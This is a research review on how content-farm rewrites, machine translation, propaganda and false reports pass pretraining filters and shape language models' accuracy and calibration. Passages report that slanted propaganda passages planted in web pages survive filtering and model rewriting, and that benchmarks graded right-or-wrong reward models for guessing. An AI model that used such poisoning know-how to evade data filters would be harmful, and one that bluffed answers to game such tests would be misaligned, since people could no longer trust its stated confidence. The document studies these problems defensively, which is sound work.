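The faulty text passed FineWeb's and C4's filters more often than raw pages did, but only because just 28.1% of the raw pages were in English. If nearly all the raw pages that passed were in English, then about 31% of English pages passed FineWeb's filters and 54% passed C4's. On that assumption, the faulty text passed FineWeb's filters less often than ordinary English pages did, and passed C4's about as often.

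Most deletions of the faulty text came from a formatting rule, not from its errors. Much of the text resembles technical documentation, and the same rule removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate.

The quality classifiers, tested separately, rated the faulty text higher than real pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave it an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for FineWeb pages. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of it above the cutoff, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. The faulty text was also more predictable than typical FineWeb pages, so a filter that favored predictable text would have ranked it higher too. The results might differ for news, since these classifiers seem to give technical explanations high scores whether or not they are correct.

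Some of this material gets through. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls for nonsense pages from a single tool and found one such page.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated web pages to which an outsider had added a slanted passage averaging 37.5 words. They measured how many of these pages survived each stage of a pipeline modeled on Dolma 3's.

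| Stage | Share of remaining pages that passed |
|---|---|
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All three | 5.5% |

Deduplication removed no further pages. When the pages kept their ordinary text instead of the slanted passages, 7.2% survived, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. So most of the loss came from the rate at which these filters discard web text in general. The filters score whole pages, and a few slanted sentences barely change the score. One false sentence in an otherwise normal news article should have as little effect.

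Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, but this did not reliably remove false or slanted claims either. In a further test by Graf and colleagues, about two-thirds of the slanted claims survived.

### Filtering by source and topic

Builders can instead exclude whole websites or subjects. Bergmanis and colleagues did both for TildeOpen, a model from the Latvian language technology company Tilde. They examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language and removed sites with poor machine translation or other unwanted content. They also removed sites with more than four subdomains, which typically contained spam, and applied public and custom blocklists. Some of the blocklists covered sites that spread Russian propaganda and that authorities in the European Union had banned.

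Propaganda remained in the Russian data after this step, so the team used software to sort the documents into 200 topics by the words they contained. The team then deleted every topic whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Source filtering can remove a content farm's entire output, including rewrites that no detector would recognize. It avoids the main weakness of quality classifiers because it blocks a site's pages however well they are written. But someone has to find the site first, and a review of the 300 most frequent domains will miss farms that spread their articles over thousands of small sites. Blocking a site also does not remove copies of its articles on other sites. This is a serious gap because few of the matches in the audit of Chinese state media were on listed sites.

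Topic filtering removes copies on unlisted sites, but it also deletes accurate text on the same subjects. It would probably delete an independent Russian outlet's report on the war in Ukraine along with the propaganda, as well as many ordinary history pages. The remaining training text would contain less Russian propaganda, but also less of the Russian-language reporting that contradicts it.

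## What theory predicts about repeated and false reports

Rewritten news that passes the filters changes how often a corpus states each claim. Theory about language models suggests how this should affect accuracy and calibration, but none of it is specific to news, and the experiments that test it use math problems, movie facts and invented people.

### When confidence follows frequency

The simplest assumption is that a model's confidence in one version of a claim equals that version's share of the pages that make the claim. Suppose five newspapers independently report the ferry fine. Four print the correct sum, $48,000, and the fifth prints $84,000 by mistake. Content farms then rewrite the fifth newspaper's story.

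| Rewrites of the false report | Pages with the wrong sum | Model's confidence in the wrong sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| 11 | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| 50 | 51 of 55 | 93% |

After eleven rewrites, three-quarters of the pages give the fine as $84,000, and the model's confidence in that figure exactly matches this share. That confidence is badly miscalibrated as an estimate of the actual fine, because the rewrites added no evidence about it.

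Copying can do harm even if the farms have no preference for errors. In an example with 100 events, each event has four correct reports and one wrong one, and farms pick one report per event at random and rewrite it eleven times. In about 80 events they pick a correct report, and the model's confidence in the right answer rises from 80% to 94%. In the other 20 they pick the wrong one, and the model gives a wrong answer with 75% confidence. Accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, while average confidence rises from 80% to 90%. The expected calibration error stays at 0.20, but three-quarters of it now comes from confident wrong answers, whereas before the copying all of it came from too little confidence in right ones.

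### How well the assumption holds

Experiments support the direction of this effect better than the exact percentages. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes four small models trained on two conflicting values for the same fact. One of them, GPT-2 XL, gave the two values average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, compared with 0.66 for a value with no rival. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes existing models trained further on sentences about people, with some facts appearing more often than others. Preference for the more frequent candidate rose in all nine runs, but about ten times as steeply in a Ministral model as in a Llama model.

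Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favor the truth when correct and incorrect answers are equally frequent. He trained small models from scratch on math problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the incorrect solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct one 59%. When they all followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct one 49%, showing no preference for the truth. Under the consistent rule, the model's preference depended on frequency. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of test pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90%.

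The small advantage that correct answers have over random errors probably does not carry over to news. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic from other problems, which makes a correct solution more predictable than a random mistake, but no rule makes a fine of $48,000 more predictable than one of $84,000.

The assumption also fits some models better than others. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have had only pretraining, are well calibrated even when the researchers group answers by meaning instead of wording. Chatbots go through further training, called post-training, which can change this. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on a multiple-choice test before post-training and worse calibration after.

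### Learning which sources to trust

A model could avoid the result calculated in the table by giving some pages more weight than others. Database researchers have methods for doing this when they know which source supplied each claim. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy from a third. A majority vote among the three independent sources finds the right employer for four researchers and ties on the fifth. Adding the two copiers makes the vote wrong for three of the five.

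Their method gives more weight to accurate sources and less to copied claims. Estimating a source's accuracy requires knowing which claims are true, and deciding which claims are true requires knowing which sources are accurate, so the method alternates between the two until the estimates settle. It detects copying mainly from shared mistakes. Suppose two independent newspapers are each right 80% of the time and every question has five equally likely wrong answers. They will both give the right answer 64% of the time, but the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 5). Two sites that repeatedly make the same mistakes are therefore probably not independent.

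Under the same mathematics, those accuracy figures mean that each independent report multiplies the odds for its answer by 20. Four reports against one therefore make the correct ferry fine more than 99.9% likely. A system that weighs evidence this way but fails to notice the copying would count the eleven rewrites as independent, and would give the correct fine about one chance in 26 billion. In this example, a model that reasoned from the number of reports would be far more overconfident than one that only matched their frequency.

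Ordinary pretraining has no step for detecting copies, and the pages usually come without the web addresses that would identify their publishers. The model could still learn to give more weight to certain styles or named outlets. Krestnikov cites experiments in which models given conflicting information favored formal, polished text, a preference that would also benefit fluent rewrites.

### Facts that appear only once

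A separate line of theory covers what a model produces when its training data contains nothing on a subject. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that, under certain conditions, a calibrated model must generate false statements at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

The proof uses the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates how likely the next observation is to be something new. Suppose 1,000 documents each state one fact, and 200 of those facts appear in only one document. Any of the documents could have arrived last, and its fact would have been new only if no other document stated it. That is true of 200 of the 1,000 documents, so the chance that the next document states a new fact is about 20%.

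Calibration has a special meaning in this theorem. It compares how often a model generates statements with how often such statements occur in fresh text from the same source. To match that text, the model must devote about 20% of its output to facts it has not seen. Nothing in the corpus separates those facts from plausible falsehoods, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% comes out false. The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

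false statements ≥ facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The first two terms are rates, and n is the number of documents. The guarantee is empty for a corpus of 1,000 documents because the last term alone is 0.22, which is more than the 20%. For a billion documents, the last term falls to 0.0002, while the 20% can stay the same. Kalai and Vempala also constructed a calibrated model whose rate of false statements does not exceed the share of facts seen once, so no general minimum can be much higher.

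The theorem has several conditions:

- The documents are independent samples from a source that does not change.
- Every statement in them is true, and each document states at most one fact.
- The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule or pattern reveals them.
- Falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, and no unseen statement is much more likely than the others.

Without the last condition, some unseen facts may be much more probable than others. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the error term then grows with the corpus, and a large enough corpus leaves no guarantee.

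Local news often consists of arbitrary facts that appear once, such as a ferry fine that only one newspaper covers.

### What copying does to the estimate

Now suppose that content farms make one copy each of 100 of the 200 reports whose facts appear only once. The corpus then has 1,100 documents and only 100 facts that appear once, so the estimate falls from 20% to 9%. The copies add no new facts, and the chance that the next original report contains an unseen fact is still 20%.

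The estimate fails because copying violates the first condition. The Good–Turing argument treats every document as a separate draw, but a copy depends entirely on a document already in the corpus. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data "contains duplicates" and is not independent. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that the theorem counts statements by meaning, so a round-trip translation that states the same fact counts as a repeat even if deduplication software misses it.

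Careless rewriting also violates the condition that all the data be true. If 20 of the 100 copies get the fact wrong, each in a different way, then 20 false claims appear once, along with the 120 true ones. The estimate is then 140 in 1,100, or 13%, and one in seven of the claims it counts is false.

The effect of copying on the estimate depends on which stories the farms choose. Sites that depend on traffic presumably prefer stories that many outlets have already covered. In that case, most local facts that appear once in the corpus would still appear only once, and the extra pages would mainly repeat facts that already appear many times.

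### Errors in the data and tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The new formula also works for more kinds of fact. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term of the older formula would be 0.82, which is large enough to leave no guaranteed minimum error rate. The corresponding term in the new formula is 2/364, or less than 0.006.

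Both theorems assume error-free training data, so the error rates they give are minimums. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the corpus contains falsehoods, which base models may replicate, but they give no formula for how many. They note that post-training reduces some learned errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training seems less likely to correct a wrong figure for an obscure fine, because the people who run it would have to know about the mistake.

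"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes some of the errors that remain to how models are tested. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a model that is 25% sure averages 0.25 points by guessing and gets none by saying it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade this way. The paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. With a penalty of three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

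*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper in Nature, tested a simple remedy on 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice and declined to answer if the two replies disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%. Its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

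Checking whether a model gives the same answer twice should catch guesses much better than copied errors, because repetition in the training data can make the model give a wrong answer consistently. Suppose a model picks each answer as often as its corpus states it. If one of five pages states the wrong ferry fine, two replies agree 68% of the time, and 6% of the agreed answers are wrong. If eleven rewrites of that page are added, two replies agree 63% of the time, and 90% of the agreed answers are wrong.

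### Repetition in an experiment

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how repetition, false statements and calibration are related by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with very simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 statements from the movie database IMDb, each naming an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration, which the formula subtracts, also rose.

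The researchers gave extra weight to some of the training statements, which has much the same effect as adding a second copy of each. Doing this for about 6% of the data halved the rate of false statements in some cases, but it also made the models less well calibrated. The models produced the weighted statements more often and produced fewer combinations they had never seen.

Next they fine-tuned four older language models on 10,000 invented biographies, in which between 15.5% and 99.8% of the facts appeared once. In the main test on one of them, T5-Small, 5% of the examples appeared ten times in the last third of training. False statements in the model's free writing fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about where it was before the repetition began, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

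The timing of repetition had opposite effects in different model designs. Repetition late in training increased false statements in two GPT-2 models, whose basic design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repetition at the start reduced them by 8% to 10%, and repetition at both the start and the end had little effect in any model. Copies of a news story may be scattered throughout pretraining, and none of these schedules reproduces that pattern.

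Miao and Kearns conclude that removing every duplicate may not be the best policy. Their results do not justify keeping content-farm copies, because the examples they repeated were all true, chosen at random and copied exactly. They also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

### Predictions that experiments can test

Accurate copies of a true report may help a model recall it. To test this, researchers could take facts that a corpus states once, add faithful rewrites of half of them, and add the same amount of unrelated text for the other half. The model should answer more questions correctly about the rewritten facts than about the others. Rewrites should help little with facts that were already common, and not at all with events that no page reports.

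Copies of a false report should make a model more confident in the false answer. In the table of ferry fines, the wrong answer becomes as likely as the correct one after three rewrites and reaches 75% after eleven. If a model's confidence rises more slowly than that, it is discounting the copies in some way. Varying the style and named source of the rewrites would help show how it discounts them.

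Copies of a report, whether true or false, should also make frequency a worse guide to independent confirmation. For example, a model might see two sets of facts, with each fact stated identically on 12 pages. In the first set, 12 reporters checked each fact separately, while in the second, 11 sites copied a single reporter who is right 80% of the time. A model that follows frequency would be almost certain of the facts in both sets, but it would be right nearly every time on the first and only 80% of the time on the second.

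## Training experiments with reworded, translated and low-value text

Researchers have often trained models on reworded or translated pages, many of them hoping to improve the models. Accurate rewording has mostly helped or made little difference, which suggests that rewording alone doesn't make text harmful. Translated and low-value text have had more mixed effects. These experiments try to keep the facts true, so they test the effects of wording and repetition, not of false reports. None singled out content-farm articles, and few measured calibration.

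### Several wordings of one fact

The clearest evidence comes from experiments with invented people, since a model cannot have read about them elsewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on the biographies alone, for 540 passes. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

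With one biography per person, the model could complete the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came first. Varying the text raised the score greatly with the same model and training settings.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
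| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li also report that translating biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40%, but they give no details of that test.

To find out why variety helped, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. With one fixed biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had learned to predict the employer from the preceding sentences, which are missing when a question gives only the person's name. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier was right nearly every time as soon as the model had read the person's name. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025),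 which uses similar biographies, also treats varied wording as crucial for learning facts instead of memorizing text.

By the same logic, a model trained on 50 verbatim copies of the ferry story might recite it but fail to answer when asked how much Summit Ferries paid. A few accurate rewrites could make that fact much easier to retrieve.

Real corpora probably need less rewriting than this experiment suggests. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into the initial training instead of adding them afterwards, one biography per person was enough for 86.6% accuracy. Varying the biographies of only some people also raised accuracy for the others. The web contains many questions and answers, and varied coverage of many people and events, so a model may be able to retrieve a fact from a story that appears in only one wording.

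Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, compared copies with paraphrases under more realistic conditions. They took partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and resumed training on the models' usual corpus. They inserted 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into this text. The models saw a passage ten times in identical wording, ten times in different wordings, or only once. Repeated passages came 100 training steps apart.

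The researchers then measured the probability the model assigned to the correct endings of test sentences. Some test sentences came straight from the passage, some reworded it, and others required combining several of its statements. These probabilities rose each time the model trained on a passage, then declined as it trained on other text. Identical copies produced a larger immediate gain than paraphrases, even on reworded test sentences, but the model forgot them faster. When the measurements ended at 2,000 steps, the gains from copies and paraphrases were similar.

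The table shows how quickly the 7-billion-parameter model forgot. Each figure is proportional to the share of the gain lost each time the interval since the model's last encounter with the material grew by a fixed factor, so lower is better.

| Test sentences | After 500 billion tokens: copies | After 500 billion tokens: paraphrases | After 1.5 trillion tokens: copies | After 1.5 trillion tokens: paraphrases |
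|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording as the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Combining several statements | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Paraphrases therefore had a modest advantage over copies in the middle of training and almost none near the end, whereas the effect in the biography experiment was huge. But both kinds of repetition raised the probability of the right answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model never learns a fact if the gaps between encounters are long enough for it to forget the fact each time. If they are right, accurate rewrites would be most useful for stories that few outlets cover, which are probably the stories that content farms copy least.

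Storing facts in varied wording also seems to take up little extra room in a model. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, measures knowledge in bits, where a choice between two equally likely answers is one bit. GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about two bits per parameter after training on each person's facts 1,000 times. They stored slightly less when the wording never changed, apparently because they used some of their capacity to memorize sentences.

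The same paper describes a version in which Llama 2 wrote 40 biographies of each person and sometimes added invented details. The models' capacity for the intended facts fell only slightly. This suggests that the added clutter did little to stop the models from storing those facts, but it doesn't show that the models were accurate, because the measurement excluded the invented details. A model could have stored someone's employer correctly and also learned a hobby that Llama made up.

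### Rephrased web pages

Developers now apply the same idea to real web pages. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced WRAP, in which a language model rephrases pages before another model trains on them. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two variants inspired by it. One rewrites Common Crawl pages in clear, well-organized English resembling Wikipedia, and the other turns them into questions and answers. The question format may help because, as Allen-Zhu and Li found, a model that sees questions early in training learns facts in a form it can use to answer them.

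Rephrasing has reached the scale of a full pretraining corpus. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared different instructions, rewriting models and source texts, then used the best combination to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. A developer would be unlikely to generate that much rewritten text if rewriting alone damaged models.

The quality of the source text matters more for the comparison with content farms. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) used scores for educational and technical content to separate better Portuguese pages from worse ones, and compared original and rewritten versions of each. Models of two sizes were given 10 billion tokens of continued pretraining and tested on a Portuguese benchmark. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that rewritten text can improve benchmark scores even when the original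 page was of lower quality. Text that improves these scores may still contain some false claims.

Rewriting can also reduce the variety that made the invented biographies so effective. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports fewer different two-word sequences in rewritten pages than in an equal number of high-quality original pages. When the researchers compared documents by meaning, pages that software had rephrased in the style of Wikipedia mostly formed a separate cluster. If many content farms use the same chatbot, their articles may differ from the original story but sound much like each other.

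### How content-farm rewriting differs

A developer who rephrases web pages for training chooses the sources, keeps the originals and decides how many versions of each page to use. If the results are poor, the developer can change the rephrasing instructions or leave the rewrites out. Content farms choose stories for reasons such as traffic, and corpus builders usually cannot tell which pages are rewrites.

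Experimenters can also check that a rewrite preserves chosen facts. Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama write some of their biographies and rejected any that left out one of the six facts. Developers cannot do this so easily for billions of ordinary pages, because nobody has listed the facts on each page. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* that Maini and colleagues found that asking a model to rephrase more than 300 tokens at once could lose information. Many news articles are longer than that. Developers can avoid the problem by splitting long pages into sections, but a content farm has little reason to.

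Errors may also spread differently. If software rewrites the original ferry story 40 separate times, a few versions might give the wrong fine, but probably not all the same wrong one, and the correct $48,000 would still be by far the most common figure. If 40 farms instead copy one rewrite that says $84,000, the corpus repeats that error 40 times. Krestnikov's math experiments suggest that this difference matters, because only a consistent false rule removed the models' preference for correct answers.

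Deliberate rephrasing can still introduce consistent errors. Translation software that turns Inspector Fielding into a man might do so every time, even when it starts from the original. A developer's rewriting model could also repeat its errors, and using it on an entire corpus would spread them much further than one content farm could.

The rephrasing experiments therefore count against the claim that rewriting is harmful in itself, but they do not show whether careless rewriting is harmful. Training on the round-trip version of the ferry story, for example, might help a model remember the fine while teaching it the wrong sex for the inspector. A test that covered only the fine would show only the improvement. To detect the harm, researchers would have to compare each rewrite with its source, find the facts that changed and test the model on those.

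### Machine-translated text

Wang and colleagues ran the largest translation experiment. They translated 100 billion tokens of English from FineWeb-Edu into nine languages, using a fairly small translation model that handled each sentence in isolation. They then trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 1.5 trillion tokens of the original English and the translations.

On tests of language understanding and everyday reasoning, TransWebLLM averaged 45.1% across the ten languages. Meta's Llama 3.2, a model of the same size trained on about six times as much text, scored 42.2%. Google's Gemma, with twice as many parameters, scored 45.7%. TransWebLLM did especially well in languages with little text online, scoring 44.4% in Swahili against Gemma's 40.2%. These results show that a model trained mainly on translations can be competitive, but they do not isolate the effect of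 translation. The other models differed in data, design and amount of training, and Wang and colleagues did not train a matching model on native speakers' writing.

Wang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, in three languages. It comes closer to measuring factual reliability than their other tests. The table also includes two later versions of their model. For the first, they continued training on a mixture of the translated pages and ordinary web text in all ten languages. For the second, they added computer-written quiz questions, code, and questions and answers from the web.

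| Model | English | Swahili | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransWebLLM | 22.9% | 34.0% | 27.1% |
| With ordinary web text added | 21.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| With quizzes, code and answers added | 25.6% | 22.1% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (1.3 billion parameters) | 23.4% | 24.2% | 25.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.3% | 27.4% | 27.1% |
| Gemma (2.6 billion parameters) | 21.9% | 25.0% | 27.1% |

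These results show no sign that translated pages made the model less truthful. In Swahili, the version trained only on FineWeb-Edu and its translations did best, and the Swahili score fell by 12 points as the researchers added other material. In Welsh, the scores barely differed. The English scores provide little evidence about translation because the model was trained on original English text.

Such tests may not reveal damage in a small model, because a model that has learned few facts from clean text cannot show much loss when the text contains errors. TransWebLLM averaged 25.7% on a version of the MMLU exam in nine languages, where guessing gets 25%. It scored 24.7% in English, so translation cannot be the main reason for its low scores.

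Translation did seem to affect the quality of the model's language. On a test of French grammar and vocabulary, TransWebLLM scored 65.1%, while a version trained with 45 billion tokens of ordinary web text, less than 3% of the total, scored 74.8%. On questions about everyday life in Indonesia, written by Indonesians, TransWebLLM scored 48.8%, about what guessing would get, and the version with ordinary web text scored 57.6%.

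The researchers did not train a comparison model on translations alone for the same extra time, so part of these gains could come from the additional training. But that training added only 6% to what the model had already received, so it probably doesn't explain most of a ten-point gain. The more plausible explanation is that translated pages are weaker examples of natural French and contain little about Indonesian life.

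The choice of translation software mattered less. In a comparison limited to English, French, German and Spanish, a model trained on translations by the sentence-by-sentence system scored 47.2% on average. A model trained on translations by the language model Mistral 7B, which translated longer passages at a time, scored 46.7%.

These findings do not apply easily to round-trip translation. Translating a good English page into Swahili can add knowledge that few Swahili pages contain, but translating an English news story into Swahili and back only adds another English version, and each of the two translations can introduce mistakes. Wang and colleagues also started with pages selected for their educational value, whereas a content farm may translate anything.

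Nobody appears to have published a data ablation that adds round-trip-translated text to a pretraining corpus and then tests factual recall. Researchers have used such text for narrower tasks. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) lists an experiment with Yelp reviews in which translating the training examples into French and back raised a classifier's accuracy by 1.65 points. The classifier only had to judge how favorable a review was, and a paraphrase usually preserves that even if it gets a detail wrong.

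*Conciseness* (2022) describes a model that learned to shorten sentences. Each training pair contained a sentence and its round-trip translation, with the longer version as the input and the shorter as the desired output. The pairs often contained synonym swaps, such as "nearly" for "almost", which the researchers regarded as noise, but they still found the training useful. Neither experiment shows whether a model would learn the wrong sex for Inspector Fielding.

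### Low-value text

The 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models* tests whether pages that may be accurate but contain nothing useful to learn interfere with learning from other pages. One-eighth of the training tokens came from biographies of the people the model was tested on. The rest described people from a separate set of 100 million, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them.

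The researchers trained the model for longer so that it still saw each useful fact 100 times. Any loss therefore came from the added text rather than from seeing the useful facts less often. They also tried putting a special marker at the start of every useful biography, much as a corpus builder could put "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia article.

| Added text | Marker on useful text | Times model saw each useful fact | Knowledge stored, compared with 100 times and no added text |
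|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | No | 100 | Up to 20 times less |
| 100 million people | No | 300 | 3 times less |
| 100 million people | No | 600 | 1.5 times less |
| 100 million people | No | 1,000 | 1.3 times less |
| 100 million people | Yes | 100 | 2 times less |
| 100 million people | Yes | 300 | About the same |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | No | 100 | About the same |

When models encountered each fact 100 times in training without the added text, the best ones stored at least one bit per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the facts about roughly two million people. A twentyfold loss would reduce that to about 100,000 people.

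Copies of popular stories most resemble the last row. If 50 sites restate the ferry story, they repeat the same few facts, which use almost none of the model's capacity for other facts. Content farms could do more damage by publishing many unique, trivial details, such as a different invented career for every fake expert. However, low-value text made up seven-eighths of this training data, and no audit has found a corpus with close to that share of rewritten news. The useful and useless biographies also followed the same format, which may have made them harder for the model to tell apart than a scientific article and a celebrity rumor.

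The marker worked even though the model had no information about which text was valuable. The model evidently learned that marked biographies were worth learning from because their facts came up again. Restoring the web addresses that text extraction usually removes would take little effort, but the experiment used one marker for all the useful text. News copied across thousands of sites would carry thousands of different addresses, many of which the model would see only a few times.

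Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, studied low-value text from social media. They continued pretraining four existing chat models, with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on about 1.2 million tokens of posts from Twitter, now X. They then briefly trained the models again to follow instructions. One comparison used short, popular posts as junk and long posts that nobody had liked or shared as the control. In the other, GPT-4o mini sorted posts by quality and counted conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait as junk.

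The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores on difficult school science questions when it reasoned step by step. Before training on any posts, it scored 77.2%.

| Share of junk in the posts | Short, popular posts as junk | Sensational posts as junk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

Sensational posts, which resemble content-farm articles more closely than short, popular posts do, did not visibly lower this score until they made up all of the training text. Short, popular posts lowered it more, but by less than one point when they made up 20% of the text. Popularity had an effect apart from length. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the score was 54.1% with popular posts and 70.7% with unpopular ones.

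The models mainly stopped reasoning before they answered. In more than 70% of the wrong answers the researchers analyzed, the model had skipped reasoning altogether. Training it on ten times as many instructions helped, but left it 17.3 points below the original model. This is evidence that a small amount of unusual text can change how a model behaves if it is trained on nothing else for a while. It is weak evidence about news in a large mixed corpus, because articles are much longer than posts and the model is also trained on other material throughout. The experiment also does not show that the models forgot scientific facts.

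### Newspapers as an ingredient

Rewritten news might also affect models by replacing original reporting in their training data. To estimate that effect, researchers first need to know what original reporting contributes. In Norway, rights holders wanted compensation if developers used their work for training, and the government asked the National Library to measure the value of that work. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting experiments, in which researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters with and without publishers' books and newspapers.

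The researchers trained a base model on about 256 billion tokens, without the restricted material. They then trained separate copies of it on different parts of that material, for about another 40 billion tokens each. The newspaper part had 47 million documents and 9 billion words.

| Additional training text | World knowledge | Fairness and truthfulness | Norwegian language | Total of nine skills |
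|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 53.5 | 38.3 | 414.0 |
| Newspapers | 41.6 | 48.0 | 58.2 | 440.4 |
| Nonfiction books | 41.1 | 56.5 | 52.5 | 427.4 |
| Fiction books | 39.7 | 48.0 | 41.2 | 408.2 |

Training on newspapers greatly improved the model's Norwegian and hardly changed its score for world knowledge. Its score for fairness and truthfulness fell, but that score combines a test of social bias with a Norwegian version of TruthfulQA, so the drop may not reflect more false answers. The paper doesn't describe a base model that received the same amount of extra training on its original data, so comparing newspapers with books is safer than comparing newspapers with the first row.

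A separate comparison was also inconclusive on facts. The researchers trained two models from scratch, one with all the restricted books and newspapers and one without. The restricted text raised the world knowledge score from 41.1 to 43.4 and lowered the fairness and truthfulness score from 53.5 to 51.0. When they repeated the comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model, both effects reversed, with world knowledge falling from 53.3 to 51.5 and fairness and truthfulness rising from 51.3 to 54.6.

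The experiment probably understates how much models learn from newspapers. Even the base corpus contained 3.3 billion words from newspapers that were free to use, and the knowledge tests were general quiz and science questions, which a model can often answer from other sources. Fan and colleagues had the same difficulty when they removed news publishers from an English corpus and saw no loss on their tests. Questions about particular local events, such as which company an inspector fined, would give a better estimate of what a model loses when original reports disappear.

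### What happens to calibration

Most of these experiments cannot show whether rewritten text makes a model overconfident. Allen-Zhu and Li, Wang and colleagues, and de la Rosa and colleagues scored the models' answers or output. Xing and colleagues' main results cover reasoning, reading of long texts, safety and personality. Chang and colleagues measured the probability assigned by the model to correct endings, which is closer to confidence, but that probability could rise because the model knows more, even if its calibration has not improved.

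*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports the expected calibration error of models trained with and without metadata conditioning, which places information about a document, such as its source, at the start of the document during training. The training text was artificial and followed formal grammars. Calibration improved during training in both cases, with no significant difference between them. The study measured calibration across predictions of every next symbol in text without conflicting claims, so it does not show whether source labels would stop a model from becoming overconfident about a story that many sites had copied.

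Changing the facts in pretraining text can affect calibration. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on text in which the names of people, places and other entities were anonymized. The aim was to make the models rely on documents supplied with a question instead of on remembered facts. These models were better calibrated than standard ones, and the advantage persisted when the training data was increased to 20 billion tokens. It was largest when the supplied documents were incomplete or misleading.

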